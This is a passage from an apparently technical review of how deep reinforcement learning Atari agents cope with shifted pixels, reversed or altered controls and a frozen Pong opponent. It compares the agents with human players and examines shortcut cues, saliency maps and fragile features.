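Shifting an object can also make almost no difference to the score. One HackAtari variation of Bowling moves the bowler to the right. DQN went from 34 points to 36, C51 from 46 to 45, i-DQN from 42 to 43, M-DQN from 33 to 37, PPO from 67 to 63 and IMPALA from 45 to 39, and the intervals overlap or touch in every case. The ball rolls from left to right, so the shift moved the bowler along the lane without changing the aim.

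Raw scores are the better guide here because the random-play score of 63 for the original game is doubtful. With that baseline, DQN's two extra points would count as a 140% improvement. The baseline also has the same interval, 54 to 65, as PPO's score with the shifted bowler, so one of them may be a copying error.

### What the network receives

The preprocessing shrinks 160 columns to 84, so a one-pixel shift moves a shield by about half a pixel in the network's input, and a three-pixel shift moves it by about 1.6 pixels.

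Suppose a shield begins 42 columns from the left of the screen, and the program sets each input pixel to the average brightness of the columns it covers. The input pixel at the shield's edge covers columns 41.9 to 43.8, so 95% of it is shield. Moving the shield one column to the right reduces this to just over 40%, which changes the input pixel's shade of grey. After a shift of three columns, that input pixel contains no shield, and the edge lies in the next one.

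DQN failed when the shields moved by less than 2% of the screen's width, even though every object was still in a familiar part of the screen.

### Why convolution does not give immunity

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so one might expect it to treat a shifted object like the original. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, worked out when this is true. Let $r(x)$ be a filter's response at position $x$. If the filter moves across the picture one pixel at a time, a shift of the picture by $\delta$ simply shifts the responses by $\delta$, and their total stays the same:

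$$\sum_x r(x-\delta)=\sum_x r(x)$$

An image classifier that uses only such totals would give the same answer wherever in the picture the object was.

Most networks skip some filter positions to save computation. The step between one position and the next is called the stride. For example, a filter with a stride of 2 may be centred only on even pixels. If it responds only when a certain corner lies exactly at its centre, it will respond to a corner on an even pixel but not to the same corner moved by one pixel, which falls between two positions.

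Smoother responses would avoid this. According to the sampling theorem, more than two samples for every cycle of the finest detail are enough to reconstruct the responses in between, so the total is again the same after a shift. Azulay and Weiss point out that common network designs don't take this condition into account.

The 2013 Atari network uses a stride of 4 in its first layer and 2 in its second, for a combined stride of 8. The second layer's responses move unchanged from one cell to another only if the image shifts by a multiple of 8 input pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 64. Eight input pixels are about 15 columns on the original screen. After a shift of one or three columns, the shield's edge usually stays in the same cell but produces different responses there.

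Blurring the responses before skipping positions only partly solves the problem, because a network also applies a nonlinear step, typically one that sets low values to zero. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright point in either of two neighbouring positions. After blurring and a stride of 2, the first version becomes (0, 4, 4, 0) and the second (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. If the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

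Max-pooling, another common technique, keeps the largest response in each small patch. A feature can move within its patch without changing the result, but moving into the next patch can change it. IMPALA's network uses max-pooling where the DQN network uses large strides, which may make IMPALA's network less sensitive to shifts. We can't confirm this from the Space Invaders scores because the two agents were also trained by different methods.

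A game-playing network also depends on position because the agent needs the ball's location, which would be lost if the layers added up the responses over the whole picture. The 2013 network passes all 2,592 values from its second layer to 256 units, using 663,552 weights. The filters are the same across the screen, but each unit has a separate weight for every filter in every cell, so what the network learns about a paddle in one cell does not automatically apply to a paddle in the next. The agent would therefore depend on absolute position even if every stride were 1.

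### How often one pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks that classify photographs. They showed each network 1,000 photographs, shifted each photograph by one pixel without searching for the worst shift, and counted how often the answer changed. For two versions of ResNet50, a widely used network, the answer changed for 6% and 14% of ordinary crops. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it changed for 20% and 29%.

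Two of their other results support the stride explanation. When they trained classifiers on the early layers of a network, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers, which come after more skipping. They also trained a small network with no skipping. It was about as accurate as an ordinary one, around 80%, and shifts never changed its answers. Networks with added blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time on shrunken photographs.

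These classifiers were trained on many randomly shifted crops, but Azulay and Weiss found that this taught them to ignore shifts mainly in pictures similar to the training pictures. Photographers tend to put a dog's face in the middle of the frame, for example. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the classifiers' answers for typical photographs of this kind, but it changed them nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones.

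Atari games are a far more extreme case. In Space Invaders, the shields stand in the same columns at the start of every game. No training frame shows a shield one pixel further to the right, so training never rewards an agent for treating the two positions alike.

Larger and newer classifiers are steadier, but they still react to shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on a very large collection of images. A random one-pixel shift changed its answer for 2.4% of photographs. When they chose the worst one-pixel shift for each photograph, the figure rose to 6.5%. They also used the network's internal description of each photograph to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. The worst one-pixel shift changed which picture was most similar for almost 38% of photographs. A shift can therefore change the internal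 description a good deal without changing the final label.

These percentages don't translate directly into game scores. A classifier labels each photograph once, but a shifted shield stays shifted for the whole game, so an agent that reacts badly to it can repeat the same mistake in every wave.

Korkmaz tested game agents with the whole picture shifted and compared these shifts with computed noise. An impact score of 1 again means the largest possible loss.

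| Game | Shift in the two directions, in pixels | Impact | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 and 1 | 1.00 | −21 |
| Bank Heist | 1 and 1 | 0.985 | 13 |
| River Raid | 1 and 2 | 0.935 | 988 |
| James Bond | 0 and 1 | 0.865 | 70 |
| Time Pilot | 2 and 2 | 0.623 | 3,560 |

The Pong agent lost every point. Random play in Blüml and colleagues' tests scored 13 in Bank Heist and 1,534 in River Raid, so the agents given shifted screens did no better than random in Bank Heist and worse in River Raid. The losses are much larger than those of most agents in the one-pixel shield test, which is unsurprising because the shift moves every object on the screen, including the ones the agent controls. If Korkmaz shifted the picture after shrinking it, a one-pixel shift would also move it by about two columns or two and a half rows of the original screen.

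Pong is the most revealing case because good play depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and shifting the whole picture doesn't change that. An agent that compared the two heights would have played as before.

### Misread pictures and memorised movements

An agent may fail after a shift because its network no longer responds properly to the object, or because it processes the object correctly but continues with movements that suited only the old position. For example, a DQN playing Space Invaders might have learned to stop where its shots just miss the edge of a shield. If the shield moves three pixels to the right, it may block shots from that spot.

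Korkmaz's whole-screen shifts isolate the first cause because they don't change the game's memory. An agent that replayed a winning sequence of moves without looking at the screen would score just as well, so the damage must come from how the network processes the shifted picture. When a researcher moves an object in the game itself, as in the tests with the paddle and the shields, either cause could be responsible.

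Memorised movements probably don't fully explain the failures with the raised paddle. When the paddle is raised by three pixels, a ball falling at 45 degrees meets it only three pixels to the side of the old meeting point, and the paddle is often wide enough to hit the ball without moving differently. Failure to identify the paddle isn't a full explanation either, because the A3C agents still did poorly when they received its exact pixels as extra input layers. Those layers pass through the same kind of network, with weights that depend on position, and the network had never received them with the paddle at that height.

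Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, found more direct evidence of habit. They rebuilt Breakout to start games from any arrangement of bricks, and tested two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. In one test, they left a single brick blocking a tunnel through the wall. A player who understood the value of the tunnel would aim for that brick, but the agents sent the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged. The first agent favoured the right side of the screen, and the second favoured the centre column.

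The same agents coped well when the ball started at unusual angles, including some they may never have seen in training. The better-trained agent cleared the level at least once from almost every angle. This is evidence that the agents had not memorized a fixed sequence of button presses, which would fail as soon as the ball took another path. They had learned to follow the ball but usually returned it to the same places. Foley and colleagues also mention that the agents may have learned only to keep the ball in play, without aiming it.

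Ye, Khalifa and colleagues report a clearer case of a memorised direction in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They trained agents on a simple game in which the player collects a key and takes it to a door. In training, the key and the door were always to the player's left. When both were on the right, the agents rarely won, and recordings of their play showed that they had simply learned to go left.

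Ye and colleagues then rotated and cropped the view so that the player was always in the centre and facing up, which should have removed any sign of which way was left. The agents still went left because they had picked up the direction from how the player's image looked after rotation, so the researchers had to replace that image with a plain square. The test moved the key and door much further than a few pixels, but it shows how an agent can win in training without learning to locate its target.

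The evidence on the shifted shields is mixed. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, agents could not have succeeded by blindly replaying actions, because each game began after a random delay and the emulator sometimes repeated an action. The researchers also tested a PPO agent that sees objects as plain masks, which show their positions without the details of their appearance. Its score fell from 826 to 803 with a one-pixel shift and to 589 with a three-pixel shift, so simplifying the objects' appearance did not protect it. But another PPO agent with object-based input scored 1,557 on the original game and 1,555 after the three-pixel shift.

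A direct test would first move the shields only in the picture, and then only in the game's memory while the network still receives the old picture. Failure in the first case would mean the DQN had misread the picture, while failure only in the second would mean it had relied on movements that no longer fit the game.

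## Reversed controls and small changes in how actions take effect

Reversed controls change only what the buttons do. In Pong, the ball's flight, the opponent and the scoring stay the same. Two of the game's six joystick actions move the paddle up and two move it down, so a full reversal has to swap both up actions with the down actions. The swap σ pairs each action with its opposite, so applying it twice restores the original controls (σ(σ(a)) = a).

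Reversing the controls leaves the game exactly as hard as the original, whereas many other alterations may make a game harder. Any policy for the original has a counterpart that presses the opposite button every time and earns the same return. Random play also scores the same in both games, so the performance change is the share of its lead over random play that the agent loses.

An untrained network would also take as long, on average, to learn the reversed game as the normal one, because its random starting weights do not tie any output to a direction. Any drop in performance after the swap therefore comes from what the agent learned before it.

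### How the paddle runs away from the ball

Let $g$ be the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle, in pixels. A simple policy for Pong is to press "up" when $g$ is positive and "down" when it is negative. If the paddle moves $v$ pixels per decision and the ball flies level, the gap changes as follows:

$$\text{normal: } g_{t+1}=g_t-v\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\qquad\text{reversed: } g_{t+1}=g_t+v\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

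Suppose the ball is 10 pixels above the paddle and $v$ is 4. With normal controls, the gap shrinks from 10 to 6 to 2. With reversed controls, pressing "up" moves the paddle down, so the gap grows to 14. The ball is still above the paddle, so the agent keeps pressing "up", and the gap grows to 18, then 22, until the paddle reaches the bottom of the screen.

The paddle stays at the bottom while the ball is above it, and returns only the balls that arrive there. An agent like this could do worse than random play, because it now steers away from the ball as reliably as it used to steer toward it. A trained DQN has a more complicated policy, so its drop in performance would have to be measured.

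### What the agent can tell from its input

A DQN receives only frames, and a paddle moving down looks the same whichever button the player pressed. Even a recording of a whole game would not show whether the controls were reversed, because any sequence of button presses under reversed controls produces the same frames, with the same probability, as the opposite sequence under normal controls.

An agent that always pressed "up" at the serve could tell from the paddle's movement whether the controls were reversed. But training on normal controls does not reward this habit, and an agent with a memory of four frames would lose the evidence shortly after the serve.

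Now suppose the input also includes the buttons the agent pressed. If $m_i$ is the paddle's movement after action $a_i$, each press changes the odds that the controls are reversed:

$$\frac{P(\text{reversed}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{normal}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{normal})}\prod_i\frac{P(m_i\mid a_i,\text{reversed})}{P(m_i\mid a_i,\text{normal})}$$

If the buttons always work, a single press shows whether the controls are reversed. If the game repeats the previous action with the usual probability of 0.25, a surprising movement may be only a repeat. Suppose the agent switches from "down" to "up" and the paddle moves down. The probability of this is at most 0.25 under normal controls and at least 0.75 under reversed ones, so the odds of a reversal at least triple. Three such switches multiply the odds by at least 27. At fifteen decisions a second, an agent could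 gather this evidence in under a second.

A record of past button presses does not help a network that has never had to use it. In normal training, pressing "up" nearly always moves the paddle up, so the record adds little to what the picture already shows. When the controls are reversed, the network receives a run of "up" presses with a falling paddle. It has not been trained on this kind of input and may respond unpredictably.

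Training with varied controls doesn't help much either if the agent has no record of its actions. If half of the training games had reversed controls, the right button in any given picture would be "up" half the time and "down" the other half. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) describes the same problem in robots. A robot's controller is the program that turns a policy's commands into motor forces, and the robot's cameras and joint sensors do not show which controller is running. A policy that learns from demonstrations with several controllers therefore averages conflicting strategies. To cope with a reversal while its weights are frozen, an agent needs both a record of its actions and training in which their effects varied.

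### Flipped Pong

Turning the screen upside down while leaving the buttons alone creates nearly the same problem as reversing the controls. A ball above the paddle now appears below it, so the agent presses "down". The paddle then moves away from the ball, which is down in the game and up on the flipped screen.

Pong's playing field is almost symmetrical from top to bottom, so a flipped picture with normal buttons is close to a normal picture with reversed buttons. The match is imperfect because the score sits above the field, so flipping the whole screen also shifts the field.

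In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) trained A3C agents on versions of Pong flipped vertically, horizontally or both ways, or with added noise, a zoomed picture, or a black or white background. They measured how fast an agent trained on one version learned another, rather than how a frozen agent scored. They expressed the area under the agent's learning curve as a percentage of the area for a network trained from scratch on the new version.

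| What the new agent starts from | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training from scratch) | 100% | 100% |
| Old network, only the output layer retrained | 35% | 7% |
| Old network, all layers retrained | 181% | 160% |
| Progressive network, one old column | 209% | 169% |
| Progressive network, two old columns | 222% | 183% |

A progressive network keeps the old network frozen as a "column" and trains a new column beside it. Each layer of the new column also receives the output of the layer below it in the old column. Part of the gain may come from the extra layers, because an untrained old column with random weights still gave a median of 131%.

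Reversed controls alone don't require deep changes to the network, because exchanging the outputs for "up" and "down" is enough. Retraining only the output layer may have done poorly because the percentages average over all the versions of Pong, including the noisy and zoomed ones, where the earlier layers may no longer suit the picture.

Rusu and colleagues also examined which layers the new agent reused after a horizontal flip, which moves the agent's paddle to the other side of the screen but leaves up and down unchanged. The new agent reused the old convolutional layers but had to relearn most of the fully connected layer because the paddle and ball were in new places. This is a problem of position, as with shifted objects, and swapping the buttons alone would not cause it.

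### People with reversed keys and joysticks

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how long people took to finish a small browser game. The player had to climb ladders, avoid an enemy and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version and told them to finish quickly using the arrow keys, without explaining the goal.

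The original game took people 1.8 minutes on average. When the researchers reversed the arrow keys, so that "left" moved the figure right and "down" made it jump, people took close to 3 minutes and died more often. A version with the whole game window rotated by 90 degrees took about as long as the reversed-key version, and the difference was not significant.

Reversed keys made the game take roughly two thirds longer, but they did not stop people from finishing. Drawing the objects as plain blocks, which hid what they were, slowed people more (4.3 minutes). These results are only loosely comparable to those of a trained agent, because each person played only one version, so those with reversed keys had never practised the normal game. They had to overcome a general habit of using arrow keys, and their average time also includes working out what to do with the key and the door. Dubey and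 colleagues did not test a learning agent on reversed keys.

Fine control takes much longer to relearn than a simple platform game. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore glasses that turned his view upside down and left to right. Many later experiments have also reversed people's vision or movement. In a modern version, *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* (2010), Abdelghani and Tweed had five people move a cursor to a target with a joystick that worked backwards in both directions. The target jumped once during each movement, so people had to correct their course as well as aim.

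At first, the five people tended to aim and correct in the wrong direction. After 3,000 to 4,000 attempts over three or four days, all five were close to their normal accuracy and speed. Each attempt lasted at most two seconds, so 3,000 attempts amount to at most 100 minutes of practice. Two people never worked out how the joystick related to the cursor, and none felt that thinking about it helped.

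A one-dimensional example shows why learning can make a reversal worse at first. Suppose the cursor moves by $k$ for each unit of a command, and the brain's estimate of $k$ is $\hat k$. If the brain corrects its next command in proportion to the error $e$, at a learning rate $\eta$, the next error is

$$e'=(1-\eta k\hat k)\,e$$

With $\eta k\hat k=0.2$, an error of 10 shrinks to 8 and then 6.4. If the joystick reverses, $k$ changes sign but $\hat k$ does not, so the error grows to 12 and then 14.4. The person can recover only by revising $\hat k$, and Abdelghani and Tweed conclude that their participants did this.

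People may also learn a separate skill for the reversed setting and keep the old one. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control in a manual tracking task* (Yang, Cowan and Haith, 2021), ten people followed a fast, unpredictable target with a mirrored cursor, and ten others did so with a cursor rotated by 90 degrees. Both groups improved within one session. When the researchers restored the normal cursor, the rotation group still compensated by about 32 degrees, but the mirror group showed no clear after-effect. The researchers infer that the mirror group had built a new way of controlling the cursor instead of adjusting the old one. However, the mirror group's learning was incomplete, and its aim at stationary targets did not clearly improve with practice.

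Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*, tested three kinds of deep reinforcement learning algorithm on a mirror task. People get worse at first under a mirror, but the algorithms kept improving as before. This does not mean that they would cope with reversed buttons in a game such as Pong, where the swap changes which actions earn rewards. The mirror changed where the hand appeared to land, but the same actions still earned the same rewards, and the algorithms chose their corrections from actions and rewards or from a model they had already learned.

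### Trained agents with shuffled actions

Researchers do not seem to have published a score for a standard Atari agent that was frozen and then tested with its buttons swapped. The mechanism makes a large drop in score very likely in Pong, but the size of the drop and its variation between games are unknown.

The closest published test, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023), uses a simple grid called Darkroom. The paper studies Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on records of another algorithm as it learns. The transformer receives the history of observations, actions and rewards, so it can improve at a new task without changes to its weights. In Darkroom, it received its coordinates and had to find a hidden goal. Each action was a sequence of three moves, such as "up, up, left", and the training set contained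 50 of these sequences.

The success rate fell when the researchers shuffled the 50 actions or replaced them with new ones, even though the transformer had a full record of what each action did. Adding shuffled sets to the training data did not help. Sinii and colleagues attribute the drop to the output layer, in which each output stands for a particular action. Their alternative, Headless-AD, gives every action a random code and draws new codes at each training step, so the transformer can learn what a code does only from the history. The transformer outputs a code, and the program takes the action whose code is most similar. Headless-AD kept a high success rate on shuffled and unfamiliar actions.

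Shuffling 50 compound actions is a far bigger change than swapping "up" and "down", and coordinates are a much simpler input than a screen image. Still, the result shows that a record of past actions, even with some variety in training, may not be enough for a network to adapt to changed controls.

Varied training did work in another experiment on a dark grid. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of earlier moves and their results. They shuffled the effects of the actions from one task to the next, so the right prediction depended on the record. The transformer played almost optimally within one episode on 20 arrangements it had not seen in training.

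Lee and colleagues trained their transformer to predict the best action for each task, whereas Algorithm Distillation trains one to imitate a learner that begins with poor moves. The tasks also had different numbers of actions, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

### The same joystick on another robot

An agent can also fail when every button still does what it did before. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three small motors. The agent watches the game through a camera aimed at a five-inch screen. The system takes about 165 milliseconds to move the joystick after a signal appears on the screen, which is similar to a person's reaction time.

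The researchers trained agents on six games for six hours each: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. They then froze the policies and tested each one on both the robot it had learned with and a second, identically built robot with another joystick of the same model. In all six games, the policies did worse on the second robot.

In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Javed and colleagues attribute this to timing. At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds, or a tenth of the total response time. If a paddle moves four pixels per frame, a joystick that responds one frame late leaves the paddle four pixels out of place. This would explain the near misses, and the losses were largest in games that required precise timing.

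These agents did have a running average of their recent actions. But they had trained on only one robot, so training had not taught them to use that average to adjust to another. They illustrate why an agent needs experience with varied controls as well as a memory of its actions.

In Pong and Kangaroo, the researchers also let the agents continue learning on the other robot. Their scores dropped after the change, but the agents clearly regained some of the loss with further learning over the next six hours. The speed of the recovery is uncertain because there were only two or three runs per game on the other robot.

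### Counting the time to recover

The first score after a reversal says little about whether a player can adapt, because anyone's first press will go the wrong way. A fairer test would also record how long the player takes to recover. Let $M$ be the player's score before the swap, $R$ the score of random play, and $M_t$ the score after playing with the new controls for a time $t$. The share of the player's skill that has returned is

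$$f_t=\frac{M_t-R}{M-R}$$

The test could report both the first value of $f_t$ and the time it takes to reach, say, 0.9. If one agent starts at 0 and reaches 0.9 after twenty seconds, while another starts at 0.5 and stays there, the second would rank higher on the first value alone, even though it never adapts.

Researchers should report results for frozen agents separately from results for agents that keep learning. A frozen DQN cannot adapt to reversed controls, so its low score mainly reflects the test conditions. For an agent that keeps learning, the natural comparison is with learning from scratch. The reversed game is exactly as hard as the original, so the original training run already shows how long that takes. If the agent takes just as long to recover, its earlier skill has not helped it.

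The learning method itself can slow recovery. A DQN trains on random samples from its last million stored frames. If it stores one entry per decision and makes fifteen decisions a second, an hour of play adds 54,000 entries. After an hour with reversed controls, about 95% of its training samples would still come from the old controls, which no longer apply. Emptying the store at the swap would avoid this, but the agent would first have to detect the swap. The Physical Atari agent uses a partial remedy, taking 4 of every 16 samples from its most recent experience.

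A good test should also require the player to find out what the buttons do. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) covers a related skill, working out which of several figures on the screen one controls. In simple video games, 124 people were nearly optimal at this, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal.

Some newer agents have to discover their controls as part of the task. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a small model that practised on browser games with only a general instruction to discover the controls and make progress. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without written instructions, in which models have to work out the rules, the goal and what to do. Researchers have tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on it. Both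 tasks are closer than a frozen DQN's test to what a person faces with a strange joystick, but learning new controls is still different from overcoming a habit after mastering the old ones.

The robot policy of Yang, Finn and Sadigh comes closest to adapting to altered controls. Before a task, it receives examples of commands and the movements that followed, recorded with the controller it is about to use. With its weights frozen, it succeeded in 50% of trials with controller types it had not trained on, and in 52% with unfamiliar controller strength settings.

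Yang, Finn and Sadigh also point out that knowing what a command does may not be enough, because a different controller can call for a different strategy. When plugging in a USB connector, a robot with a soft controller can press the plug against the port and feel its way in. With a stiff controller, the same movement jams the plug, so the robot has to line it up first. In Pong, an agent with swapped buttons can play exactly as before by pressing the opposite button, but one with a slow joystick needs a new strategy because it has to start moving the paddle earlier.

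## What the failures show about learned and human perception

A small change that ruins an agent's score but leaves people's play intact seems to show that the agent sees the game differently. The argument has four steps:

1. People play as well after the change as before it.
2. The agent fails.
3. An agent that perceived the game as people do would not fail.
4. So the agent perceives something else.

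The first premise is false for reversed controls, which made people take about two thirds longer to finish Dubey and colleagues' browser game. It is plausible for pixel shifts, since volunteers' scores did not collapse when the shields moved in Space Invaders, though their scores were already low. It is trivially true for noise smaller than one grey level, because ordinary screens cannot show such noise. Game researchers have mostly assumed that the premise holds for stronger noise.

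The second premise, that agents fail, holds for some trained networks but not others. With the shields one pixel out of place, DQN lost 70% of its lead over random play, while PPO lost none.

The third premise is the weakest. An agent that perceives every object correctly can still play badly, because it may act on the wrong object or make a movement that does not suit the situation. An agent can also perceive less than a person does and play as before, for example when converting the image to grey removes a change of hue. The best evidence on this premise comes from Pong.

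### Relying on the opponent in Pong

Pong's program moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They noticed it while studying agents that receive a list of objects, calculate relations such as distances, and choose moves with a readable decision tree. In one Pong position, the tree chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

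A correlation of 0.99 is good enough to play by. If the ball's height has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the best linear guess from the opponent's height has a typical error of

$$40\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx 5.6 \text{ pixels}$$

A paddle that reaches eight pixels on either side of its centre would usually still hit the ball. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

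To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both their own agents and ordinary pixel-based ones dropped to about the level of random play. Blüml and colleagues used the "lazy enemy" version, in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. The table gives their scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
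|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) |
| M-DQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |
| Volunteers | −15.2 (−18 to −10) | −12.2 (−17 to −6) |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The opponent freezes just when the agent must predict where the ball will go. Suppose the paddles are 120 pixels apart and the ball rises one pixel for every three it moves horizontally. The ball arrives 40 pixels above where the opponent hit it, so an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle waits in the wrong place.

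DQN and PPO each lost about 85% of their lead over random play, and IMPALA lost about 10%. The volunteers' lead grew by about 55%, but their intervals overlap so much that the gain may be chance. The volunteers clearly adapted better than DQN but did not play much better, because DQN's score only fell to roughly their level. IMPALA still beat their average by 18 points. Beginners who miss most balls have probably not learned to use the opponent as a guide, so the change had no such habit to disrupt. Experts might have this habit, but the study did not test them on the altered game.

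A simple model shows why training does not settle which cue an agent uses. Let $b$ be the ball's height and $o$ the opponent's, and suppose the agent moves its paddle to

$$w\,o+(1-w)\,b$$

In normal play $o$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so an agent with $w=0.9$ scores about as well as one with $w=0.1$. When the opponent freezes and the two heights differ by 40 pixels, the agent with $w=0.9$ misses its target by 36 pixels and the one with $w=0.1$ misses by 4. DQN may have ended training with a high $w$ and IMPALA with a low one, though nobody has measured this. If PPO used a network like IMPALA's, according to the paper's appendix, the network's design alone cannot explain why IMPALA held up.

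One possible objection is that the agents used the opponent because they could not see the tiny, flickering ball properly. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They trained PPO agents on different kinds of input, and every agent scored a perfect 21 in normal Pong.

| What the agent receives | Score when the opponent stands still |
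|---|---|
| Ordinary grey pixels | −4.4 |
| Objects as drawn, background blanked out | 20 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 11.3 |
| A list of the objects' exact positions and properties | −21 |

The agent with the most exact information about the ball lost every point. Training had left it dependent on information about the opponent, even though its input made the ball and the opponent equally easy to use. Difficulty seeing the ball therefore can't explain the failure, which makes this result a counterexample to the third premise.

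Two other results support the same reading. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their agents learned to play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues cite earlier work in which pixel-based agents trained on the altered versions did as well as those trained on the original. A pixel-based network can therefore learn to play from the ball, but normal training does not require it to.

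The reason blanking out the background helped so much is less clear, since Pong's background is almost empty. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers favour relations between neighbouring things, and the ball is next to the paddle when it bounces. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the HackAtari study, the pixel-based PPO agent fell to −15 instead of −4.4, and the agent with the blanked background fell from 18 to 12.

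The scores of the pixel-based agents don't show where their paddles went, so they can't confirm that these agents followed the frozen opponent. The paddles may instead have drifted into a corner because the unfamiliar combination of positions disturbed the network in some other way. The comparison with the opponent is directly visible only in the agents with a readable decision tree.

### Why heat maps missed it

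Researchers had examined Pong agents long before 2024, mostly with heat maps, also called saliency maps. A program blurs or masks a small region of the picture and records how much the network's output changes, or estimates the change from a gradient. It then colours the regions where the change is largest.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used such maps on an agent that beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle. After the winning shot, it showed mainly the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had overfitted to this opponent. They were close to the truth, but the map did not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as its cue.

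The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, but this does not establish that the agents played sensibly. In the simple model above, changing either $o$ or $b$ changes the target for any $w$ between 0 and 1, so a map would highlight both objects. The map shows which regions affect the output, but not what the network calculates from them or which cue it follows when two conflict. In ordinary play, the ball and the opponent almost never give conflicting cues.

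*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a home-made version of Pong with two opponents. One always followed the ball, while the other followed it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. The paper suggests that agents trained against the first opponent were likely to generalise poorly because its paddle also showed where the ball was. The idea was therefore already in print, though for a home-made game, when Delfosse and colleagues called the problem "previously unknown".

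Heat maps have the same weakness in games other than Pong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on heat maps. Forty of them tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

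Atrey and colleagues then tested the well-known claim that a Breakout agent aims for gaps in the wall of bricks. The evidence for this was a heat map that lights up around a gap. If the claim were true, mirroring the wall should also mirror the heat map. It did not, even when the researchers mirrored the ball and paddle too, so the agent had not learned a general rule about gaps.

They recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses and changes in the game's state to test them. Blurring a patch produces a picture that the game could never draw, so a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network plays. Freezing the opponent in the game's memory separates the two cues and still produces pictures of a real game.

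### Fragile features, shortcuts and an unvarying game

Reversing the controls in Pong shows that agents can fail without misperceiving anything. Failures caused by faint noise or a shifted screen need a different explanation, and researchers have proposed several. One is that networks use patterns that are real but too faint for people to see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

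$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A fragile feature meets the first condition and fails the second. For example, suppose every pixel is 0.0005 brighter in one class and 0.0005 darker in the other, on top of random variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. Nobody could see the difference, but averaging 28,224 pixels shrinks the random part to 0.02/168, or about 0.00012, so the average identifies the class almost every time. A network that uses this average is relying on a real difference between the classes, but an attacker can reverse its answer by shifting each pixel by 0.001 in the other direction.

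Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in photographs. They added faint noise to each training picture until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. The new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the noise must have carried information that applies to normal pictures. The researchers note that this does not rule out other causes of the same weakness.

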